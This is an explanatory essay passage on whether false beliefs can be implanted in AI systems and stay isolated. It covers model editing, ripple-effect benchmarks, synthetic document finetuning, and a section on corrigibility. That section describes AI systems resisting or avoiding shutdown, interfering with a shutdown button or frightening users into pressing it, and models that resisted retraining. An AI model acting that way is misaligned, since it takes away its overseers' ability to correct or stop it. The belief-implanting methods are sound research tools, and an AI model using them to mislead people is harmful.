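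A system that practised on random pairs of three-digit numbers would rarely be corrected on 222 + 222 itself, which is only one of 810,000 ordered pairs. However, a system that has learned to add digit by digit uses the same steps for 222 + 222 as for 221 + 222 or 322 + 222. Whenever it gets one of those sums right, training reinforces the steps that lead to 444, so training counters the false belief far more often than 222 + 222 appears.

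Contrary evidence may not remove the belief either. Like Dora, who was certain that the tower was in Rome, a reasoner that is certain of the sum can blame the evidence. If it counts 444 bolts, it can conclude that 111 are missing. The builders may also have less to do than the commenter suggests. A reasoner that believes the sum has no obvious reason to remove the protection, since it would think the protection keeps misleading evidence from undermining a truth. But a curious reasoner would wonder why this sum needed protection when no other sum did.

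The commenter also expected consistency checks to cause trouble, because a system that looks for general principles will compare them with particular cases and try to resolve any conflict. It could work out without any experiments that 222 + 222 can't be 555 if 111 + 111 is 222 and four 111s make 444. This makes the false sum easier to detect than a false location for the Eiffel Tower.

A consistency check doesn't reveal which belief is wrong, so a reasoner could keep the false sum by treating it as an exception. Sensible reasoners often accept exceptions. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, for example, but 1900 was not. However, people agreed on that exception as a rule of the calendar, whereas nobody decided the total of 222 and 222. To make an exception for the sum, the reasoner would have to give up laws that support all its other sums, and it would gain nothing. The easiest explanation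 is that somebody made a mistake. A finite reasoner might still miss the conflict for a long time, for the reasons Cherniak gave, if it never brought the relevant sums together.

Whether a false sum can stay isolated depends largely on how the system stores its arithmetic. A system could memorise the answers to all one million sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999. Changing one entry would leave the other 999,999 as they were, and the system would have no general rule to conflict with the new answer. The false answer would be perfectly isolated and probably stable. But this system could not add 1,000 and 1. A more capable system can answer new questions because it has a general rule, and that rule also implies the correct answer, 444.

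The commenter's last worry was that the system might say 555 while calculating with 444. It could treat the question as a memory test for which people want an arbitrary answer. Suppose training rewards the answer 555 and also rewards success at practical tasks, such as ordering enough bolts. A system that believed 222 + 222 = 555 and one that only recited it would do equally well on the question, but the reciting system would do better on tasks that involved the sum. Training would therefore favour recitation, though only slightly if such tasks were rare.

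Practical questions could help tell the two apart. Another commenter asked whether the false sum was supposed to cover "two hundred and twenty-two plus two hundred and twenty-two", or the number of apples Alice and Bob have if each has 222. A system that answers 555 when given the digits but 444 when asked about the apples has learned a response to a string of symbols. If it answers 555 in both cases, it more plausibly believes the sum, but the error now extends to counting apples. Later experiments that trained language models on other blatant falsehoods give some evidence about how such training turns out.

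### Is accepting shutdown like a wrong sum?

Yudkowsky used the sum to explain why he expects corrigibility to be difficult. A corrigible AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. MIRI argues that this conflicts with being good at achieving goals, because a machine meant to fetch coffee can't do so once someone switches it off. A system that has learned to get around obstacles in general would have to make an exception when the obstacle is a person trying to stop it. Yudkowsky thinks training a system to make that exception is like training it to answer the sum with 555.

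In the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares compared a plan that works in a complicated world to a laser that corrects its aim when it meets fog or mirrors. People want the laser to correct for every disturbance except the ones they cause themselves.

MIRI's later account, *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), describes attempts to define such a system mathematically. The simplest version has a button that switches the system from one utility function, U₁, to another, U₂. A utility function scores outcomes by how much the system prefers them. U₁ might reward following instructions, and U₂ might reward shutting down cleanly. A system that pursues only U₁ has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button.

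A single goal that counts U₁ if nobody presses the button and U₂ if somebody does can still give the system an incentive to interfere with the button. If it expects to score 10 under U₁ and 6 under U₂, it will try to stop people from pressing it. Its designers could rescale U₂ so that both scores are 10, which would remove the incentive. But if a setback then lowers its expected score under U₁ to 7, it will have an incentive to get someone to press the button, and may try to frighten them into it. MIRI held workshops on the problem with various mathematicians, and nobody found a good solution.

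The comparison with arithmetic is imperfect because a preference is not a false belief. Yudkowsky makes much the same distinction elsewhere in his list, writing that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions but not at a badly chosen utility function. Counting the bolts can show that there are not 555 of them, but no observation could show a system that it was mistaken to want to shut down when asked. Ngo thought that training on data that rewarded obedience might make obedience about as strong a constraint as the human survival instinct, which is often strong but which people sometimes override.

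Yudkowsky would answer that the pressure comes from usefulness rather than from facts. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, so whatever makes the system better at reaching goals also puts pressure on the exception for accepting shutdown. That pressure would be strong if training rewarded finishing a task after someone had said stop, and much weaker if training consistently rewarded stopping. The difference between preferences and beliefs is also a problem for anyone hoping to build a corrigible system, because a system's failures will help correct its bad arithmetic but won't correct a gradual loss of its willingness to accept correction.

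Critics who replied to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* also doubted that the mathematical models were a good guide. One argued that people, companies, states and language models do not behave like the ideal utility maximisers in the mathematics. Another pointed out that in the sequel to a study of language models that resisted retraining, equally capable models mostly did not resist. The same critic cited Neel Nanda, who investigated models that seemed to sabotage their own shutdown and concluded that they were confused about their instructions. An employee of Palisade Research, which had run the shutdown tests, answered that some models still avoided shutdown when told very explicitly which order took priority.

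The sum illustrates well why an exception to a general skill can be hard to train. It is much weaker evidence that an exception about shutdown would fail, because wanting to stop when asked involves no logical contradiction, unlike the answer 555 in ordinary arithmetic.

### Acting as if a falsehood were true

Another of Yudkowsky's readers replied that anyone able to build an artificial general intelligence could easily make it believe the sum, and that doing so could be useful for safety. The safety benefit may not require a false belief. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed instead changing what an agent cares about, so that it keeps its accurate beliefs but cares only about what happens in worlds where a chosen falsehood, X, is true.

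Let u be the agent's original utility function. Its new utility function, U, equals u if X is true and 0 if X is false. The utility it expects from an action a is then

E[U | a] = P(X | a) × E[u | X, a].

The first factor is the probability of X if the agent does a. The second is the utility that an agent certain of X would expect from a. If the agent's actions don't affect the probability of X, the first factor is the same number, p, for every action. Multiplying every action's expected utility by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best, so the agent makes the same choices as an agent certain of X.

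Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and a 99 per cent chance that it is in Paris. The agent can buy a ticket to either city, and seeing the tower is worth 10.

| Ticket | Value to an ordinary agent | Value to an agent certain of Rome | Value to Armstrong's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 9.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |

Armstrong's agent buys the ticket to Rome, although it would say, if asked, that the tower is almost certainly in Paris. Its beliefs about France, the Seine and old postcards stay the same. More evidence for Paris lowers p but does not change the agent's choice, as long as p stays above 0.

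In Armstrong's agent, however, the side effects that a false belief would have had on other beliefs appear in actions instead. The agent would pack an Italian phrasebook. It would trust the tour guides whom Dora dismissed as incompetent, but it would still act as if they were wrong, because they are wrong in the only worlds it cares about.

The agent stops acting like a believer when it can influence X. It would gladly pay to have the tower shipped to Rome, whereas a believer would see no need. The shutdown button is a more serious case. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, one proposed fix amounts to making the system believe that nobody can ever press the button. Suppose the system has a 30 per cent chance of a setback and will score 10 without one and 4 with one, for an expected score of 8.2. It could plan to terrify its user into pressing the button after any setback.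 Since it is sure that nobody will press the button, it infers that under this plan there will be no setback, so it expects 10 and adopts the plan.

An agent that cares only about worlds where nobody presses the button would reject this plan. It knows the plan leaves only a 70 per cent chance of such a world, so it expects 7 instead of 8.2. But it would also have a strong reason to stop people from pressing the button, which the system with the false belief would think unnecessary. Neither design produces a system that lets people shut it down.

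Armstrong's method also fails for the wrong sum. An agent that knows arithmetic gives 222 + 222 = 555 a probability of 0, so every action is worth 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. Its designers would have to choose a falsehood that could have been true, for example that two boxes, each labelled 222, hold 555 bolts in total. The agent would then plan for 555 bolts while still adding correctly.

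## What happens to related facts when one fact in a language model is edited?

Researchers can test experimentally whether a false belief stays isolated in a language model. They change some of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, so that it gives a new answer to one question. Then they ask it other questions. CounterFact, a widely used collection of such edits, includes one meant to make a model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris.

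### How to edit a single fact

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes a representation of each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Kevin Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find out which parts of the model recall a fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) describes the three runs in this procedure.

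1. The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and answers "Paris", while the researchers record its internal states.
2. They add random noise to the tokens that name the tower, which usually destroys the answer.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore the recorded states in one place, and measure how much of the answer comes back.

Recalling the fact depends most on the feed-forward part of the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Park and Jo found the same site in models that fill in masked words instead of predicting text from left to right, but the effect was weaker and more spread out.

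Meng and colleagues built an editing method around this site, called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). A feed-forward part ends by multiplying a list of numbers, k, by a matrix of weights, W. ROME treats W as a memory that stores a value, v, under the key k:

Wk = v.

The key stands for the subject, here the Eiffel Tower. The value carries what the model has stored about it. ROME first searches for a new value, v*, that would make the model answer "Rome". It then adds an update, Δ, to the weights so that the old key leads to the new value:

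(W + Δ)k = v*, with Δ = (v* − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk).

Here v* − Wk is the required change in the value, and u is a list of numbers as long as k. uᵀk multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For any other key, k′, the value changes by the same amount multiplied by uᵀk′ / uᵀk. So a fact about something else changes too, unless uᵀk′ is 0. ROME sets u to keep these changes small overall for a large sample of keys from ordinary text.

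ROME edits one fact in one layer. Its successor MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads the change over several layers and handles about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that both methods optimize the same objective, but ROME must store the new value exactly, while MEMIT can store a close approximation.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a stricter way to protect other facts. Let K₀ be a matrix whose columns are the keys to protect, and let P be a projection that removes whatever a key shares with them, so that PK₀ = 0. An update of the form ΔP then leaves every protected value as it was. As Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, the method looks for the Δ that minimises

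‖ΔPK − R‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + ‖ΔP‖².

K holds the keys of the facts to edit, R holds the changes their values need, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The double bars denote the size of a matrix. The first term makes the edit work, the second protects earlier edits, and the third keeps the update small.

This protection requires a larger update, as a toy example with two-number keys shows. Suppose the tower's key is (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (0.6, 0.8). If u equals the tower's key, the Louvre's value changes by 60 per cent of the change to the tower's. Removing the overlap with the Louvre gives u = (0.64, −0.48), and the Louvre's value no longer changes. But the update now has to be 25 per cent larger to have the same effect on the tower, so it may do more damage to unprotected keys. Real keys have thousands of entries, which leaves much more room for keys with little overlap.

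In this design, the key comes from the subject, so a question about the tower's height may draw on the same altered value as a question about its city. A question that starts from Paris uses a different key, so the edit may not affect it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reports, for example, that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and that changing both takes two edits.

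### The first measurements

An edit causes a missing ripple when it fails to change a fact that should follow from it. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still output France as the tower's country. An edit causes a stray ripple when it changes something that should have stayed the same, such as the tower's height. Only missing ripples help to isolate a falsehood, and only if the model keeps its old answers.

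Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced RippleEdits, the first broad test of both, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They count about 5,000 edits, but the three groups they describe add up to 4,000. Half of those 4,000 are recent facts, and the rest are falsehoods about random or popular subjects. The questions fall under six criteria, which the table illustrates with the tower.

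| Criterion | What it tests | Example after moving the tower to Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Consequences of general rules | The tower is in Italy |
| Compositionality I | Combining the edit with facts about the new object | The mayor of the tower's city is the mayor of Rome |
| Compositionality II | Reaching the edit from another subject | The best-known tower by Eiffel's company is in Rome |
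| Subject aliasing | Other names for the subject | La Tour Eiffel is in Rome |
| Preservation | Keeping other correct answers when a question has several | Adding an architect of the tower does not remove the others |
| Relation specificity | Keeping unrelated facts about the subject | The tower is as tall as before |

The researchers used only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. ROME, MEMIT and an older method called MEND scored between 38 and 66 per cent on average, depending on the model. They did well with other names for the subject but much worse on logical consequences, especially for popular subjects. With ROME, the model GPT-J got 53.8 per cent of the logical consequences right for random subjects but only 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on a popular subject.

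Unintended changes to other facts were just as serious a problem. After ROME edited facts about popular subjects in the language model LLaMA, the model correctly answered only 20.6 per cent of questions about unrelated facts on the same subjects. It had answered all of these questions correctly before the edits.

A wrong answer about a related fact doesn't mean that the old belief survived, either. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers that LLaMA gave after ROME edits, and only 20.5 per cent were the original answer. In 45 per cent the model avoided answering, for example by calling the matter a mystery, and in the remaining 34.5 per cent it gave another wrong answer or unrelated text. The original answer must be more common among errors about facts that should have changed, because the sample also included facts that should have stayed the same, for which the original answer is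 correct. Even so, many related beliefs were neither updated nor left unchanged.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could use edited facts in a chain of two to four steps. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The correct answer to "Where is the headquarters of the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator?" then changes from Emeryville, the home of Pixar, to Beijing.

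The test used 3,000 questions from a set of more than 9,000 based on false edits, and a model got credit if it answered any of three versions of a question correctly. The table shows the results for GPT-J.

| | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every link recalled | Chain questions answered | The same, with reasoning written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
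| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Before editing, GPT-J answered fewer than half the questions, although it could recall every link. If it had used the edited facts as reliably as its old ones, ROME's score should have been about 34 per cent (84.6 per cent of 40.5). Most of the drop after editing therefore comes from the model failing to combine facts that it can recall one at a time.

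Later work changed how to read both tests. Zhong and colleagues corrected their set of 3,000 questions in September 2024 because some of the edits conflicted with one another. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that RippleEdits can mark sound reasoning as wrong because it takes the intermediate facts from an outside database. Suppose a model is edited so that someone graduated from a certain university, and the question is where she lived. If the model places the university in a different city than the database does, it can reason correctly and still be marked wrong.

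Huang and colleagues measured the two kinds of ripple separately for five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5 per cent of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but the edits also ruined 64.7 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit did somewhat better than average on the first group but ruined 71.2 per cent of the second, despite its protected keys. Protecting a general sample of knowledge evidently does little for the facts closest to the edit, and isolation depends on those facts.

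### What should have changed?

We can say that an edit failed to change a related fact only if we know how that fact should have changed. Hase and colleagues list twelve problems with model editing, several of which make this hard to determine. The right conclusion from a new fact depends on the model's background beliefs, which editors rarely check. Many edits are also compatible with more than one possible world. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both from another country. The AGM theory of belief revision left the same kind of choice open in the tower example.

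The problem is worse for absurd edits. If a model is edited to believe that the Moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether it should also believe that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock. Researchers would like to be able to make such edits to test how far they can control a model, but nobody can list the consequences. The consequences of ordinary edits can also be uncertain. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should affect how likely we think it is to be venomous, but experts may disagree about how much.

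Another problem on the list is how much consistency to expect. An agent that worked out every consequence of each new fact would have no time for anything else, so it is reasonable for a model to miss some consequences of an edit. A further problem is that a model can express uncertainty in two ways, and an edit may change only one of them. The model can give "Rome" a probability of 80 per cent, or it can be certain to write "Rome, I am 80 per cent sure". The remaining problems include the missing context of edits and the doubts about whose beliefs a model holds, both discussed earlier, and two practical difficulties in building tests, which are vague claims and the shortage of known mistakes to correct.

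Hase and colleagues built a simplified setting in which they could calculate what should follow from an edit. They took people, places and other items from the database Wikidata and generated simple sentences about them, including some deliberate errors. Some facts made others more likely. For instance, where a person studied affected their probable occupation. They used this text, which contained 100,000 true basic facts, to train a model with 83 million parameters (adjustable numbers, usually weights). The model memorised more than 90 per cent of the facts.

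They compared it with an exact Bayesian reasoner that learned from the same sentences by counting them. If the text links a subject and a relation to a particular object n times out of N, and there are M possible objects, the reasoner gives that object a probability of

(1 + n) / (M + N).

When one fact depends on another, the reasoner averages over the possibilities for the other fact. Suppose it assigns a 95 per cent probability to a woman having studied at a certain university, and 60 per cent of that university's graduates in the text are politicians. That alone gives her a 57 per cent probability of being a politician. The reasoner treated an edit as many new sentences, either 1,000 or just enough to make the new fact 95 per cent probable.

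In one of the 5,000 test cases, the edit changed Grace Stone Coates's place of study to San Salvador University. The Bayesian reasoner then changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model gave the new university as her place of study but did not give politician as her occupation. The next table shows how often the language model matched the Bayesian reasoner across the cases where the most likely answer to a dependent question should have changed.

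| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| The fact that depends on it | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| The same two relations for another subject | 0.91 and 0.98 | 0.90 and 0.98 |

The score fell from 0.97 to 0.01 because the Bayesian reasoner's answer had changed and the model almost never gave the new one. This doesn't mean that the model forgot 96 per cent of these facts. If it kept its old answers, the new falsehoods were almost perfectly isolated, but the score alone doesn't show whether a wrong answer was the old one or a different one. The model's answers about other subjects hardly changed.

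The model was also inconsistent before anyone edited it. The probabilities it gave to a sentence and its negation should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.22 on average. The edit made some things worse. After learning that Coates attended San Salvador University, the model still did not accept the sentence stating that this was true. Hase and colleagues note that a larger model might do better, since theirs was too small to have learned some basic logic. Cohen and colleagues similarly found that ROME did better on larger models. Most of the models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so we can probably infer little about those from the exact scores.

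### Why do some ripples go missing and others stray?

If a model stored beliefs by their logical connections, an edit would spread along those connections. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, found that it depends more on which weights two facts share. For each fact they calculated a gradient, which lists how much a small change to each weight would raise the probability of the answer. They then compared the gradients of two facts:

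GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y)).

Here qₓ and aₓ are the question and answer for fact x, P is the probability the model gives to the answer, and ∇ is the gradient. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the cosine is high, a small change to the weights that makes one answer more likely will generally make the other more likely too.

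In the researchers' running example, an edit gives Leonardo DiCaprio Syrian citizenship, so his main language should become Arabic. The more similar the gradients of the edited fact and a consequence were, the more reliably the model adopted the consequence, with a correlation of up to 0.85. The edit's effects followed gradient similarity even when logic required a different result. When asked which country DiCaprio is *not* a citizen of, the edited models still answered Syria, because the sentence and its negation had very similar gradients and the edit made both more likely. When asked what language he speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria", whose gradient was closer to the edit's than that of "Arabic". And when the researchers edited a fact in one language, a bilingual model often kept the old answer in the other, where the gradients had almost no similarity to those of the edit.

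These results are better at explaining why some facts fail to update after an edit than why others change when they shouldn't. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same, and they note that they did not establish a cause.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, looked for stray ripples between subjects that have nothing to do with each other, such as politics and music. They collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects. Their measure, called CLaRE, compares the model's internal state at the last token of each subject:

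CLaRE(i, j) = cos(hᵢ, hⱼ),

where hᵢ is the state for fact i at the deepest of the layers where editors usually make changes. A high score means that the model represents the two facts in similar ways, which the researchers call entanglement.

The researchers took 1,000 pairs of facts per model, edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the model's output for the other changed. CLaRE predicted the ranking of these changes well across five editing methods and three models, with rank correlations of about 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. This fits the formula for ROME's update, in which a fact changes in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the direction of the edit. However, the researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of changes, which tends to raise correlations, and a large change in a model's output doesn't always change its answer. *Efficiently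 Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) also attributes unintended ripple effects mainly to correlations between internal representations.

In a language model, how distant two subjects are from each other depends partly on how training happened to arrange the model's representations. Planting a false belief about the Eiffel Tower could therefore change the model's answer about who composed an opera but not its answer about which country the tower is in. Logicians who divided beliefs by subject matter assumed that a false belief would be least likely to affect distant subjects.

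Small disturbances to related facts also add up over many edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes editing up to 2,000 facts in GPT-J, one after another. With both ROME and MEMIT, answers about neighbouring facts got steadily worse, though the model lost almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT.

Closeness in meaning still matters. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model rather than replace it. They tested eight versions of Llama 3, each produced by a different method for removing dangerous knowledge of biology. They asked more than 350,000 multiple-choice questions based on Wikipedia articles at various distances from the removed topics. They measured distance with a program that compares the meanings of articles. The program occasionally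 gave odd results, such as placing an article about blood oranges among the closest to "Agent Orange", a herbicide.

With all eight methods, accuracy fell most near the target and generally recovered further away. The recovery was smooth with one method, but two others did lasting damage at every distance. The two methods that the researchers also tried on other models produced almost the same pattern each time, which suggests the spread of the damage depends more on the method than on the model. Accuracy fell much less on questions right next to the target than on the original test questions. Rinberg and colleagues think the methods may suppress particular wordings instead of the underlying ideas. Their experiment doesn't test planted falsehoods, but it shows that checking only the exact question an intervention targeted can be misleading.

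### Can an editor make the consequences follow?

ChainEdit edits a fact and some of its consequences together. Dong and colleagues searched Wikidata for regular connections between relations, such as the one between a person's city of birth and nationality, and kept the rules that the language model rated as generally true. When an edit triggers a rule, the program prompts the model for the other facts the rule requires, then makes the original edit and the ones that follow from it. If the original edit places the tower in Rome, a rule about cities and countries would lead the program to prompt the model for Rome's country and then add that the tower is in Italy.

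With MEMIT on a version of Llama 3, this raised the score for logical generalization from 18.6 to 58.7 per cent. The share of edits that worked fell from 99.8 to 90 per cent, because MEMIT works poorly when several edits concern the same subject. A modified version avoided most of that loss. The score for unrelated facts about the subject rose only from 38 to 41.9 per cent.

A rule doesn't always determine which fact should change. Siblings usually have the same father, so if an edit makes Alice and Carol sisters, one of them may need a new father. Which one depends on which family adopted the other's child. Dong and colleagues record both possibilities and let the user choose. AGM theory similarly leaves the choice to an ordering that the reasoner must already have.

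When Huang and colleagues combined ChainEdit's approach with AlphaEdit, logical generalization on Llama 3 rose only from 60.5 to 62.7 per cent. But they had given every method the same related facts to edit, and supplying those facts is most of what ChainEdit does. Their own method calculates the new values for a whole group of related facts at once, with the aim of keeping them compatible, and makes smaller changes where a fact's key is close to one that should be protected. On Llama 3 it scored 72.1 per cent for logical generalization. It scored 72.4 per cent for unrelated facts about the subject, compared with 58.7 per cent for the next best method.

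The method also rejects an edit if the planned values would not produce the intended answers, which happened with 3.7 per cent of requests. This resembles credibility-limited revision, except that the method rejects edits because they appear technically risky, not because the claims are implausible.

These methods show that a model can adopt many of a falsehood's consequences along with it, but mostly because the editor added them. If a program edits "the tower is in Rome" and "the tower is in Italy" together, a model that answers "Italy" hasn't necessarily inferred the country. An editor who wanted to isolate the falsehood could also list the tower's country, river and height among the facts to protect. Huang and colleagues found that unintended ripple effects become more common as protected facts get closer to the edited one, so these facts would be the hardest to keep unchanged.

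### Is an edit that doesn't spread a belief?

If an edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still in France, it might have an isolated belief, or it might only have learned to follow one phrase with another. Its failure to draw the consequence doesn't settle which, because people also miss consequences of their beliefs, as Anna did. Before it was edited, GPT-J failed to combine more than half of the facts in MQuAKE that it could recall separately, but that doesn't show that it had no knowledge of them.

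A model that draws the right consequences from a claim doesn't necessarily believe it. The best scores on RippleEdits came from leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On LLaMA, this scored 29 percentage points higher on average than the editing method ROME. A model prompted this way to work out what would be true if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome is only supposing that the tower is there, and its stored knowledge still places it in Paris.

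A more telling comparison is between edited facts and facts the same model learned in ordinary training. On MQuAKE, edited facts did much worse. Writing out the reasoning made no difference before editing, but it more than doubled the score after a ROME edit. Working one step at a time evidently let the model use some edited facts it would otherwise have missed, which looks a little like a fragmented belief.

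The errors with negation are harder to reconcile with belief. Someone who believes that DiCaprio is a Syrian citizen does not also name Syria as a country he isn't a citizen of. If an edited model answers "Syria" in both cases, the edit has strengthened the association between his name and the country, but the model doesn't seem to have learned the claim that he is a citizen. The failures in a second language and in the reverse direction also suggest that the edit is tied to particular wording.

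Hase and colleagues suggest that editing might have this result because a few steps of training towards a new answer are much like the ordinary training that teaches a model to predict text, and nothing in ordinary training requires the model to revise what it has already learned. But they also mention evidence that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved reliable, so models may have some capacity for rational revision that these edits don't use. The result could also come from the model's general lack of consistency.

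On this evidence, most direct edits to single facts are better described as changed associations than as isolated beliefs. Many also disturb other facts about the same subject, so they are not isolated. To count as an isolated belief, an edit placing the tower in Rome would have to hold up when the question is negated, translated or reversed to ask what is in Rome, while the model's answers about the tower's country and height stayed the same. Holding up across those questions requires the model to understand the edited fact, and a model that understands "the tower is in Rome" has what it needs to infer that the tower is in Italy.

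## Do language models keep an implanted falsehood when they reason about it?

Editing a few of a model's weights mostly changes an association between words. Researchers can also teach a model a falsehood the way it learned nearly everything else, by training it on text that takes the claim for granted. In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), a language model writes thousands of documents in which a chosen claim is true, and researchers train another model on them. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and a first set of tests. Later experiments examined what happens when the trained model has to reason with the falsehood, defend it or look for mistakes in it.

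### Planting a world instead of a sentence

Wang and colleagues begin with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. For the Eiffel Tower, the description might be that engineers took the tower apart in the 1950s and rebuilt it beside the Tiber, that Paris put up a replica, and that the original now draws millions of visitors to Italy. Language models carry out most of the remaining steps.

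1. From the universe context, the researchers draw up a list of key facts.
2. For each key fact, a language model lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as news articles and textbooks.
3. It turns each kind into specific ideas, for example a magazine's guide to reaching the tower from Rome's main station.
4. It writes several documents for each idea.
5. It criticises and rewrites each document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the universe context.
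6. The researchers train the target model on the documents, usually about 40,000 of them, as though they were ordinary text from the web.

The bare sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" leaves open questions such as whether the tower moved and what now stands in Paris. A universe context can settle these questions. In AGM terms, it specifies which of the many possible revisions to make. SDF therefore plants many of the surrounding beliefs along with the falsehood instead of trying to isolate it, much as Bruno's father gave him a story about engineers and a ship along with the claim about Rome.

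Consistency among the documents matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues first reported that the rewriting step greatly strengthened belief. Two months later they found that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, rewriting helped only modestly.

The variety of the training documents also affects whether a model uses an implanted falsehood in its reasoning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but were much less likely to use the falsehood when reasoning about something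 related to it.

### How deep does the belief go?

Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether a planted claim behaves like something a model learned in ordinary training, a property they call belief depth. They planted 24 false claims from four classes in the language model Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time.

| Class | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
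| Before the model's knowledge ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of one recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science or history |

The researchers compared prompting, AlphaEdit and SDF. For prompting, a language model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions asserting each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights while shielding other facts, they split the universe context into single sentences and edited each one into the model. For SDF, they trained the model on the 40,000 documents, about 20 million tokens in all, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

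The first group of tests measured generality, or whether the model uses the claim where it is only indirectly relevant. One of the false claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F (about 175°C). The researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that did not clearly fit either.

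Models given the falsehoods through prompting or SDF used them widely in such tasks, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. One falsehood held that financial traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci numbers, and its universe context credited the discovery to an invented researcher, Elena Marconi. The researchers asked the models whether a master's course in finance should include more psychology, without mentioning Fibonacci. The SDF model recommended more psychology and cited Marconi's work as a reason. The AlphaEdit model weighed both options and never mentioned the supposed discovery. After SDF on documents written only in English, Llama also gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

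The second group of tests measured robustness. In one, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they showed it a text that asserted the falsehood and asked what was wrong with the text. In a third, another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, pointed out contradictions and argued for the truth over four turns of conversation.

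Prompted models often gave up the claim under this pressure, and AlphaEdit also did badly. SDF models kept most of their falsehoods but had trouble keeping some of the egregious ones. In the debates, they often tried to persuade their opponent by citing supporting details from the universe context. These models had already learned their auxiliary hypotheses from the documents, whereas Duhem's physicist has to find new ones when a prediction fails.

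Reasoning for longer barely changed Qwen3-32B's belief in six falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues had implanted in it. The model is trained to reason at length before it answers, and the researchers told it to question how reliable its knowledge was and to look for contradictions. They varied the length of its reasoning in four ways, for example by asking for up to 30 steps or by cutting it off at a fixed number of tokens. The result held up to about 1,200 tokens, or roughly two pages of text, beyond which the model only repeated itself.

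In the cake example, Qwen's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still ended at 450°F. Models switched between the true claim and the false one partway through their reasoning in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. When they did, they usually switched to the truth on egregious claims and to the falsehood on plausible ones. A reasoner working alone can check a claim only against its other beliefs, and the training that implanted the falsehood had also supplied some of those beliefs.

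In the last tests, Slocum and colleagues looked inside the model with truth probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. After either prompting or SDF, the probes mostly classified the planted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims.

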